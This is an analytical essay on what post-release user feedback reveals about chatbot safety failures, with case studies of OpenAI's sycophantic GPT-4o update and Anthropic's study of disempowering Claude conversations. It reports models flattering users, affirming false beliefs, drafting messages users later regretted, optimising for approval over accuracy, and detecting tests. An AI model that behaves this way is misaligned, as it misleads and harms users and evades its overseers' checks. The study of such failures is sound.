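# How informative is post-release user feedback about model safety problems?

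## How a failure becomes a report

Post-release evidence is anything that an AI developer learns about a model's behaviour from its real use. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their safety problems include giving dangerous medical advice, flattering users' delusions, helping criminals and taking actions that nobody asked for. Developers look for such problems before release and continue to learn about them afterwards, largely from people who have no duty to report anything.

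OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new model before release. It runs the model on fixed sets of test questions. Staff who know how the model should behave spend time talking with it. Safety evaluations check for direct harms by malicious users and for bad answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Testers inside and outside the company also red-team the most capable models, which means they try to make them misbehave. The last step is a small A/B test, which gives two versions of the model to different users and compares the users' ratings and behaviour.

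*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use and that a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions. It adds that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. After release, the model is in real use at full scale, but nobody designed the sample of cases, and usually nobody checks each one.

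Evidence of a failure can reach the developer through several channels. The most familiar is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating on a response, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it wanted user feedback to uncover risks, and it ran a feedback competition through December 2022, according to *Constraining Participation* (2024). A written report to the developer gives more detail than a rating because the user describes the fault. Other users complain publicly on Reddit or X, where the developer's staff may not see the post. Some people look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and either send them to the developer or publish them.

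Other evidence does not depend on user complaints. Telemetry is data that a developer's systems record automatically, such as the length of conversations or the labels that a classifier (a model that sorts text, for example into harmful and harmless) assigns to conversations. Journalists and courts reveal individual cases, usually severe ones and often late. Developers and others also file incident reports with public authorities, in some places because the law requires it.

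### From failure to knowledge

A developer can learn about a failure from user feedback only if a user notices the failure, considers it a fault and reports it, and someone on the developer's staff then connects the report to a cause. Most failures don't make it through all of these steps, and some kinds are more likely to be lost than others.

Users won't report an error they don't notice, and errors are hard to notice when the answer reads well. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell a model's medical answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

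Users who do object may not be objecting to a fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took users' corrections from a public collection of conversations and had a model judge which would apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that about 48% would. The rest depended on the user's taste or circumstances, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and mentioned only later that it should be vegan.

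The user must then make the effort to report the failure, and few do. Earlier work summarised in *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that ratings and short replies were noisy, sparse and skewed towards plain acceptance or rejection. The best figures on sparseness come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied 372 users of a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation. Users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. A language model detected feeling, mostly annoyance, in what users typed next in about 8% of turns. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a detectable feeling, so users who showed pleasure or annoyance gave a rating about one time in ninety. This figure is rough, because the automated labels matched human judgement in only 75% of a checked sample, and it concerns satisfaction with coding help rather than safety.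 Still, it suggests that one or two per cent is a reasonable guess for the chance of reporting.

The people who report problems also differ from those who don't. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) examined a tool that drafts doctors' notes from recorded appointments in a large US hospital system. Doctors sent written feedback on 467 of 50,123 appointments. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none, and one sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. Complaints about sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety-related feedback, but apparently because one sleep specialist sent so much of it, so the figure doesn't show that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine.

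Once a correct report arrives, someone, or increasingly a model, must still recognise that it is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two language models revise faulty answers with and without the user's correction. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the fault 89% of the time with the correction and 70% without it, so the corrections contained useful information. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used the correction had fixed the fault, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It picked the fixed one in 34% of cases. That figure is uncertain because another model had decided what counted as fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed poorly with those of human annotators. On faults that the researchers had planted, where agreement was good, the judge picked the fixed answer 55% of the time. A developer that sorts complaints with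 a model may therefore be discarding some of the ones it most needs.

### Counting reports

Leaving aside the last step, the chain reduces to a product:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Here the chance of noticing is the chance that a user sees a failure and recognizes it as a fault. The chance of reporting is the chance that a user who has done both then reports it. Multiplying the two gives the reporting rate, which is the share of actual failures that lead to a report.

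Suppose a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day occasionally insults a user and occasionally gives medical advice with errors few laypeople would spot. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Per day (invented figures) | Insulting reply | Subtly wrong medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 10,000 |
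| Share of failures that users notice | 90% | 1% |
| Share of noticed failures that users report | 2% | 1% |
| Expected reports | 1.8 | 1 |

Bad medical advice is 100 times as common as insults but yields fewer reports. Users file one report for about every 56 insults, but only one for every 10,000 cases of bad advice. Staff might still deal with the medical report first because it is more serious, but they couldn't tell from their inbox how many similar cases went unreported.

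If doctors reviewed 30,000 test conversations before release, with the same mix of subjects as real ones, they could expect to find about three cases of the bad advice. They would probably have to read about a million to find one insult. On these numbers, expert review is better than mass use for finding the bad advice but worse for finding the insult.

The example also shows why little can be learned from a count of reports alone. Outsiders generally do not know how many times a product has been used, so they cannot turn the count into a rate. Fifty complaints in a month could mean one complaint per thousand uses or one per hundred million. Developers know the number of uses, but dividing by it gives reports per use, which is still not a failure rate. The hospital's 467 comments on 50,123 appointments come to 0.93%. This figure is easily mistaken for the share of errors that the doctors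 reported, but to find that share, someone would have to reread all 50,123 notes and count the errors.

Changes in the number of reports over time are somewhat safer to rely on than the number itself, provided that people's readiness to report stays the same, which it often doesn't. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot, from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about programming and other everyday applications declined, probably because people no longer found these uses remarkable enough to post about or had moved to specialised forums. The researchers treat the posts as a record of what users think is worth posting, and they warn that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated.

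Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues show that a monitoring method using only the posts available at the time could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. OpenAI's own usage research put companionship and social or emotional issues at 1.9% of messages, so a problem can be growing even in a topic that makes up a small share of use.

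### What silence shows

Developers often have no reports of a particular fault and would like to find that reassuring. A statistical rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate when someone inspects *n* cases and none shows the fault. If each case has the same independent chance *p* of showing it, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher *p* would make a clean result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

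According to the rule of three, if *n* cases contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of operations. If 10,000 inspected chatbot conversations contain no faults, the rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures daily. Finding very rare faults takes very large samples, which also limits what developers can learn by replaying real conversations through a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) notes that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million.

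The rule assumes that inspecting a case always reveals a failure if there is one. If inspection catches only a share *s* of failures, the bound loosens to 3/(*sn*). When the only inspection is users' complaints, *s* is the reporting rate, which is 1 in 10,000 for the medical advice in the example. A day of 100 million conversations without a report therefore gives the same bound on the failure rate as 10,000 conversations that a competent doctor read and found no failures in. In practice, the developer doesn't know *s*. If users might be ten times worse at spotting the failure than assumed, the bound is ten times looser, and if no user could spot it, there is no bound.

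Bayes' rule puts the same point in terms of belief. Let λ be the number of reports that one would expect over some period if the fault existed. The chance of getting none is then about e^(−λ). If the fault does not exist, and ignoring mistaken reports, silence is certain. Someone who starts out giving the fault a probability *P* should, after a silent period, give it

*P* e^(−λ) / (*P* e^(−λ) + 1 − *P*)

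If the probability that the problem exists starts at 50%, one day without reports lowers it to 14% for the insulting replies, where λ is 1.8 a day. If the medical error were a little harder to spot, so that users noticed 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, λ would be only 0.1 a day, even though the chatbot would still give the bad advice 10,000 times a day. A day without reports would then lower the probability from 50% to 47.5%. A month without reports would be much more informative, since λ would reach 3. But this relies on a guess that users notice 0.1% of cases, which nobody has measured.

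A large product gets complaints every day anyway. If fifty mistaken or unrelated complaints about medical answers arrive on an average day (another invented number), the daily total will typically vary by about seven in either direction by chance, so one extra complaint will not stand out.

People also have reasons not to report faults they notice. Dai and colleagues note in their hospital study that doctors may correct an error in the draft and move on, so a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns. The reporting of drug side effects has long had the same problem.

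### The gaps that practitioners name

The NIST report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities. Many of the complaints that Rao and colleagues collected concern one of the steps by which a failure becomes a report.

Several obstacles involve getting people to report. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or expected only unhappy users to answer them. Other participants did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and some have an interest in keeping them private. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

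Better forms and clearer reporting addresses would help with all of that, but not with harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person could observe them. The report takes this problem from the literature on incident databases. In the formula, the chance of noticing such a harm is zero, so the other terms don't matter. Telemetry might help, but participants thought developers were making too little use of it.

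The remaining gaps come after a signal has arrived. Participants said it was often unclear how anyone should respond to an anomaly. Staff often lack reference answers for checking whether an output was wrong. A developer may also be unable to see how other companies use its model in their products unless those companies choose to tell it.

The report is evidence of what practitioners were worried about in the spring of 2025. It combines anonymous remarks from workshop notes with passages from the literature, and it does not measure how many failures are lost at each point. Some of the gaps may have narrowed since then.

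### Turning scattered reports into evidence

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would address several of these gaps together. People affected by a particular AI system, possibly including users' families, would report specific experiences with it. An administrator would aggregate the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and would act when certain patterns appeared, for example by returning to an earlier version of the model.

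Dai and colleagues base their argument for aggregation partly on two American databases outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which must respond, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints taken together have never led to enforcement or legislation. VAERS, the national system for reports of adverse events after vaccination, is used to look for events that are reported more often than expected, and it has helped discover a number of side effects. Most existing reporting systems for AI are more like the Bureau's. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, handle reports one at a time. Public incident databases mostly collect news events about any AI system, which makes it hard to learn much about one model from them.

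Likes and reposts on social media aggregate feedback to some extent, but they favor faults that make good posts, such as funny or alarming ones that affect everyone. A fault that affects a small group of users in a dull way probably won't spread, however serious it is.

It matters who runs the reporting system. The developer knows when it changed the model and can fix the model, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. A customer such as a hospital can change how its staff use the tool. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may struggle to stay funded. Dai and colleagues also accept that reports will be noisy, that organised groups may try to game the system, and that people may not bother to report. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, they still knew of no such reporting system in mainstream use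 for AI.

The statistical obstacle is the unknown reporting rate, and Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, found a way around part of it. They compare groups of people and leave the overall level of harm alone. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of users but sends 17.5% of the reports, so that it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. By Bayes' rule,

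overrepresentation = relative risk of harm × relative readiness to report

where both terms on the right compare the group with the average of all users, and readiness to report means the number of reports per actual harm. The general reporting rate has cancelled out. What remains is an assumption about how far groups differ. If no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, then this group's risk must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The test updates with every new report, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group, despite all the repeated looking.

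Dai and colleagues tried the method on the actual sequence of VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021, depending on the version and the threshold. The choice of myocarditis somewhat favors the method. The researchers already knew to look for it, though an administrator at the time might have done the same after reading doctors' published case studies. Doctors also diagnose myocarditis and have a duty to report it, while few faults in a chatbot's answers have a comparable process for diagnosis and reporting.

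The method also cannot rank different kinds of fault against each other. In the invented example, users report 1.8% of insults and 0.01% of the bad medical advice, a 180-fold difference that nobody would think to correct for. It is more promising to compare reports of the same kind of fault. A developer could compare reports of wrong medical advice per conversation between two versions of its model, as long as the new version's errors were no harder to spot than the old one's. They may well be harder to spot if the new version writes more fluently and sounds more confident.

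## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good ratings, bad behaviour

Users sometimes like a model's faulty behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The users who tried it before release had liked it, but once everyone had it, many people complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

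By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

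Much of what users posted was funny, such as ChatGPT telling one user that their joke plan for a soggy cereal café had potential. Other examples were more worrying. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and treated the episode as a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

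### What OpenAI knew before launch

Results on the fixed test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that the assistant should not flatter users, as Fortune pointed out at the time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

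Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the fullest account of the A/B test in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

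Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers found the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem without entering it in the formal results. But the employees' account suggests that the team had identified the problem fairly precisely, which would make overruling it harder to excuse than if testers had felt only a vague unease.

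OpenAI saw the decision as a choice between positive test results and a few people's subjective impressions, and it went with the users who had liked the model. Its procedures favoured that choice because they allowed a bad safety test result to block a launch, but not a bad personality. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had also become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

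The good ratings were consistent with the testers' concerns. If people tend to enjoy flattery, a sycophantic version is more likely to win an A/B test, so a win is not evidence against sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after hearing from the testers, staff had put the chance that HH was seriously sycophantic at 30%. Suppose a sycophantic version would win the A/B test 70% of the time, and one without the problem 50% of the time. After a win, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 38%. The good result should have left staff slightly more worried about flattery, even if it also suggested that the update was better in other ways.

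### Ratings as target and as test

OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

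A simple model shows why the A/B test was then a poor check. Suppose that users' approval depends on how useful an answer is and on how much it flatters them:

change in approval = change in usefulness + *b* × change in flattery

Here *b* is positive if users reward flattery. An update that makes answers a little less useful (−1) and much more flattering (+4) raises approval by 1 if *b* is 0.5. Training on approval pushes the model towards whatever raises approval, and flattery may be easier to increase than usefulness. An A/B test that measures approval will record the gain but can't show whether it came from usefulness or flattery.

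The A/B test's data differed somewhat from the training data because the test also counted side-by-side preferences and how often people used the model. But flattery could plausibly raise all of these measures, so they were not an independent check on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The thumbs signal was new in April, but OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for longer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to an internal shift towards such feedback. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on users' choices. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions that were heavily trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet Schechner and colleagues report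 that these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Users' approval had therefore risen much more than measured ability a year before the April update, though some of that gain may have been real, since a model can become clearer or more pleasant to use without getting better at science.

### Why public complaints worked when the A/B test didn't

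OpenAI has not explained which signals led it to reverse the update. It says staff monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend, but it doesn't say whether the thumbs ratings fell after launch. They may have stayed high. The evidence that public posts influenced the decision comes from their timing and wording. Fortune (2025) reported that users had flooded social media with examples. On the Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in a post on X that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", the same complaint users had made in their posts.

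The small number of users in the A/B test probably doesn't explain why it missed the flattery, because the fault was not rare. Suppose that the share of flattering replies had doubled from 5% to 10% (again an invented figure). Reading 500 replies from each version would probably have revealed the rise, since a gap of five percentage points would be about three times the standard error. A larger A/B test would have measured the same approval more precisely, and the millions of daily side-by-side comparisons had not revealed the flattery to OpenAI either. Scale does help to explain the volume of complaints. If only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users posted about the problem, that would be 5,000 posts.

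The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI measured the wrong thing. The company says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, it took a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and measured how many were sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report published with the model, reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users compared with the most recent GPT-4o. An A/B test can therefore detect a change in sycophancy if someone grades the replies for it, rather than only asking whether users liked them.

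Written comments may also have helped because they give more detail than ratings. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was wrong, slow or rude, whereas one user's post called ChatGPT a "suckup", which nearly identifies the problem. But the Model Behavior team had put much the same conclusion into words before launch, and the release went ahead anyway. The public posts also put pressure on the company by embarrassing it.

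Sharing transcripts probably mattered as well. According to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in February 2026, people on X and Reddit began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. Someone who reads a stranger's transcript gets no pleasure from the praise and can see that it is undeserved. People who compare transcripts can also see that the chatbot praises everyone. This explanation fits what happened, but the posts can't prove it. A better test would be to have people rate flattering replies addressed to themselves and the same replies addressed to strangers.

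In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is a good reason to distrust quick ratings, since flattery may please users at first and annoy or harm them later. The explanation accounts less well for the complaints, because they arrived within two days.

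### The warnings that came earlier

The public complaints in April look less impressive given that OpenAI had already received a warning in March. That month, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had brought the new behaviour to the company's attention. The senders were delighted, so a system that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have filed their emails as praise.

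Some OpenAI staff had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, according to people who spoke to Schechner and colleagues. Engineers kept using the signals because they had made GPT-4o so popular. Users had begun to complain before the April update. The "suckup" post, which appears in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025), dates from 18 April, a week before the rollout finished.

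That user was probably talking to GG, the internal name for the version released in late March. Altman's admission covered "the last couple of" updates, so it included GG. But OpenAI restored GG on 28 April, making it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. After the complaints, OpenAI had therefore removed the most conspicuous form of the fault but left a milder one in place. Flattery that had built up over several updates was harder to notice than a sudden change, and someone who started using ChatGPT in April had no earlier version to compare it with.

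### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch and give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had expected the April change to be minor, and its release notes had said too little about it. Users who don't know that a model has changed are less likely to connect a new fault with the update.

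The system card for GPT-5 is the main evidence that the new measurements led to improvement. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic and chosen because they might elicit a bad response, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Sycophancy also fell in real A/B traffic. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the published results, the company had again checked a model with the measure used to train it. Flattery that the grader failed to recognise could then have survived both training and testing. This is still an improvement on thumbs, because the grader looks for flattery and is not its target. Outside testing gives some independent support, as a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 significantly better than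 its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that the company added more test sets in October 2025, including one on emotional reliance. That subject had been confined to research in April, and within six months it was part of the company's published safety checks. These scores can't show whether a team like Model Behavior could now stop a launch that users liked, which would only become clear in another case where such a team and users disagreed.

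### Users who wanted the model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, amid further protests and petitions with more than 20,000 signatures.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work, for example as a partner in a creative business. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may heighten their grief or outrage.

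A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the movement up to the end of March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors and classified them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% cited users' rights or fair treatment. Only 11% mentioned help with particular tasks or a shared history of working together. A post could count under two headings.

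These users were reporting real benefits. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But the warmth they valued was closely connected to the model's main fault. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". People briefed on the retirement said that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-4o partly because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain. By then, people who blamed ChatGPT for suicides and breakdowns were suing the company. Protesters can describe how the model helped them, but they have no way of knowing how it affected other people, and some may not have recognised harm to themselves.

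The protests were also a poor guide to how many people wanted the model. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a public question-and-answer session in October, yet when OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid that much, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

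Even so, OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure also favoured a friendlier ChatGPT. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, with Google gaining ground, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said OpenAI now balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

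## Ratings of Claude conversations: harms that users approve of

Many users who liked GPT-4o's flattery were probably not harmed by it, so their approval doesn't show whether users also approve of conversations that may be damaging them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this using two datasets from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. One was a sample of 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use between 12 and 19 December 2025. The other was a set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

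### What the researchers counted

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do afterwards, the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have such an effect. The table gives approximate rates in the December conversations, from Anthropic's summary of the study.

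| Kind of potential | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the user may come to believe something false | Claude treats technical glitches as proof that someone is stalking the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | Claude calls the user's partner toxic and says the user must leave | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
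| Action distortion: the user hands personal decisions to Claude | Claude writes the user's romantic messages, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate cases outnumber severe ones by about five to one for reality distortion and fifty to one for action distortion. The analysis of ratings combines moderate and severe cases, so its results mostly describe moderate ones.

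The potential was concentrated in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which the researchers treat as a risk factor. They estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

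A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's. That standard is lenient, since a conversation that a person graded mild and the model graded moderate would pass, and the analysis of ratings puts its cutoff between those two levels.

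Some transcripts also contained signs of what the researchers call actualised disempowerment, meaning that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of the December conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, and then came back to say they regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to return to the same chat and say so.

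### Which conversations got the thumbs-up

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the rated interactions overall. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, value judgment distortion, or action distortion. It was also higher where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but substantially lower where they had apparently acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments.

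The difference seems to depend on whether users recognised the harm. People who sent Claude's messages and regretted them said things like "I should have listened to my intuition". People who had adopted a false belief said things like "you've opened my eyes", and most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. This suggests that ratings reflect harm only when users recognise it, and that users who don't are more likely to rate the harmful conversation as a success.

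The contrast is partly a matter of definition. The classifier detected regretted actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, and adopted beliefs partly by looking for expressions of agreement, so it is unsurprising that the first got bad ratings and the second got good ones. The developer still has a practical problem, because a conversation in which Claude had confirmed someone's delusion was more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

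A developer who looked for conversations with disempowerment potential among the thumbs-downs would therefore do worse than one who picked rated conversations at random. At least four in five of the rated conversations with this potential had a thumbs-up, so the search would miss them.

### Could the users be right?

Judging by the study's examples, users may have had good reason to like some of these conversations, particularly those involving action distortion. In one example, a user with a report due at five o'clock had eaten nothing by early afternoon, could not think straight and asked Claude to decide what they should do. One possible answer told them to stop and eat immediately. Another gave the same advice but left the decision to them. The researchers' grader classified the first answer as disempowering, but many people would prefer it, and it is hard to see what harm it would do.

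The example comes from a test of whether Anthropic's training would encourage such answers. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues generated 360 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering answer from Claude, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share of the chosen answers should have risen as the sets grew. That share barely changed. The preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers as users' ratings did, but it did little to select against them. The grader was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

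The case that users were mistaken is much stronger for reality distortion. Someone who wrongly believes that their family is spying on them is worse off if Claude agrees, even if they found the conversation satisfying. For value judgments, the strength of the case is somewhere in between, because Claude hears only one side of a quarrel but may still be right about it.

The comparison of ratings has other weaknesses. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of a good recipe at the start rather than the flattery that followed. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. A randomised experiment avoids that problem, and Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues (2025). It found that talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a real conflict.

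Timing could also have contributed to the result. Approval of Claude rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations over the same period. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. The effect is probably small. If these conversations had been twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, timing would have raised their average approval by about one percentage point. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found the same pattern in every domain they checked.

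These findings are only about Claude. Another chatbot would behave differently and attract different users, so the rates and the size of the difference in ratings may not carry over to it.

### When the mix of complaints changes

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, so the new models may have contributed. However, the rise continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would more likely have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

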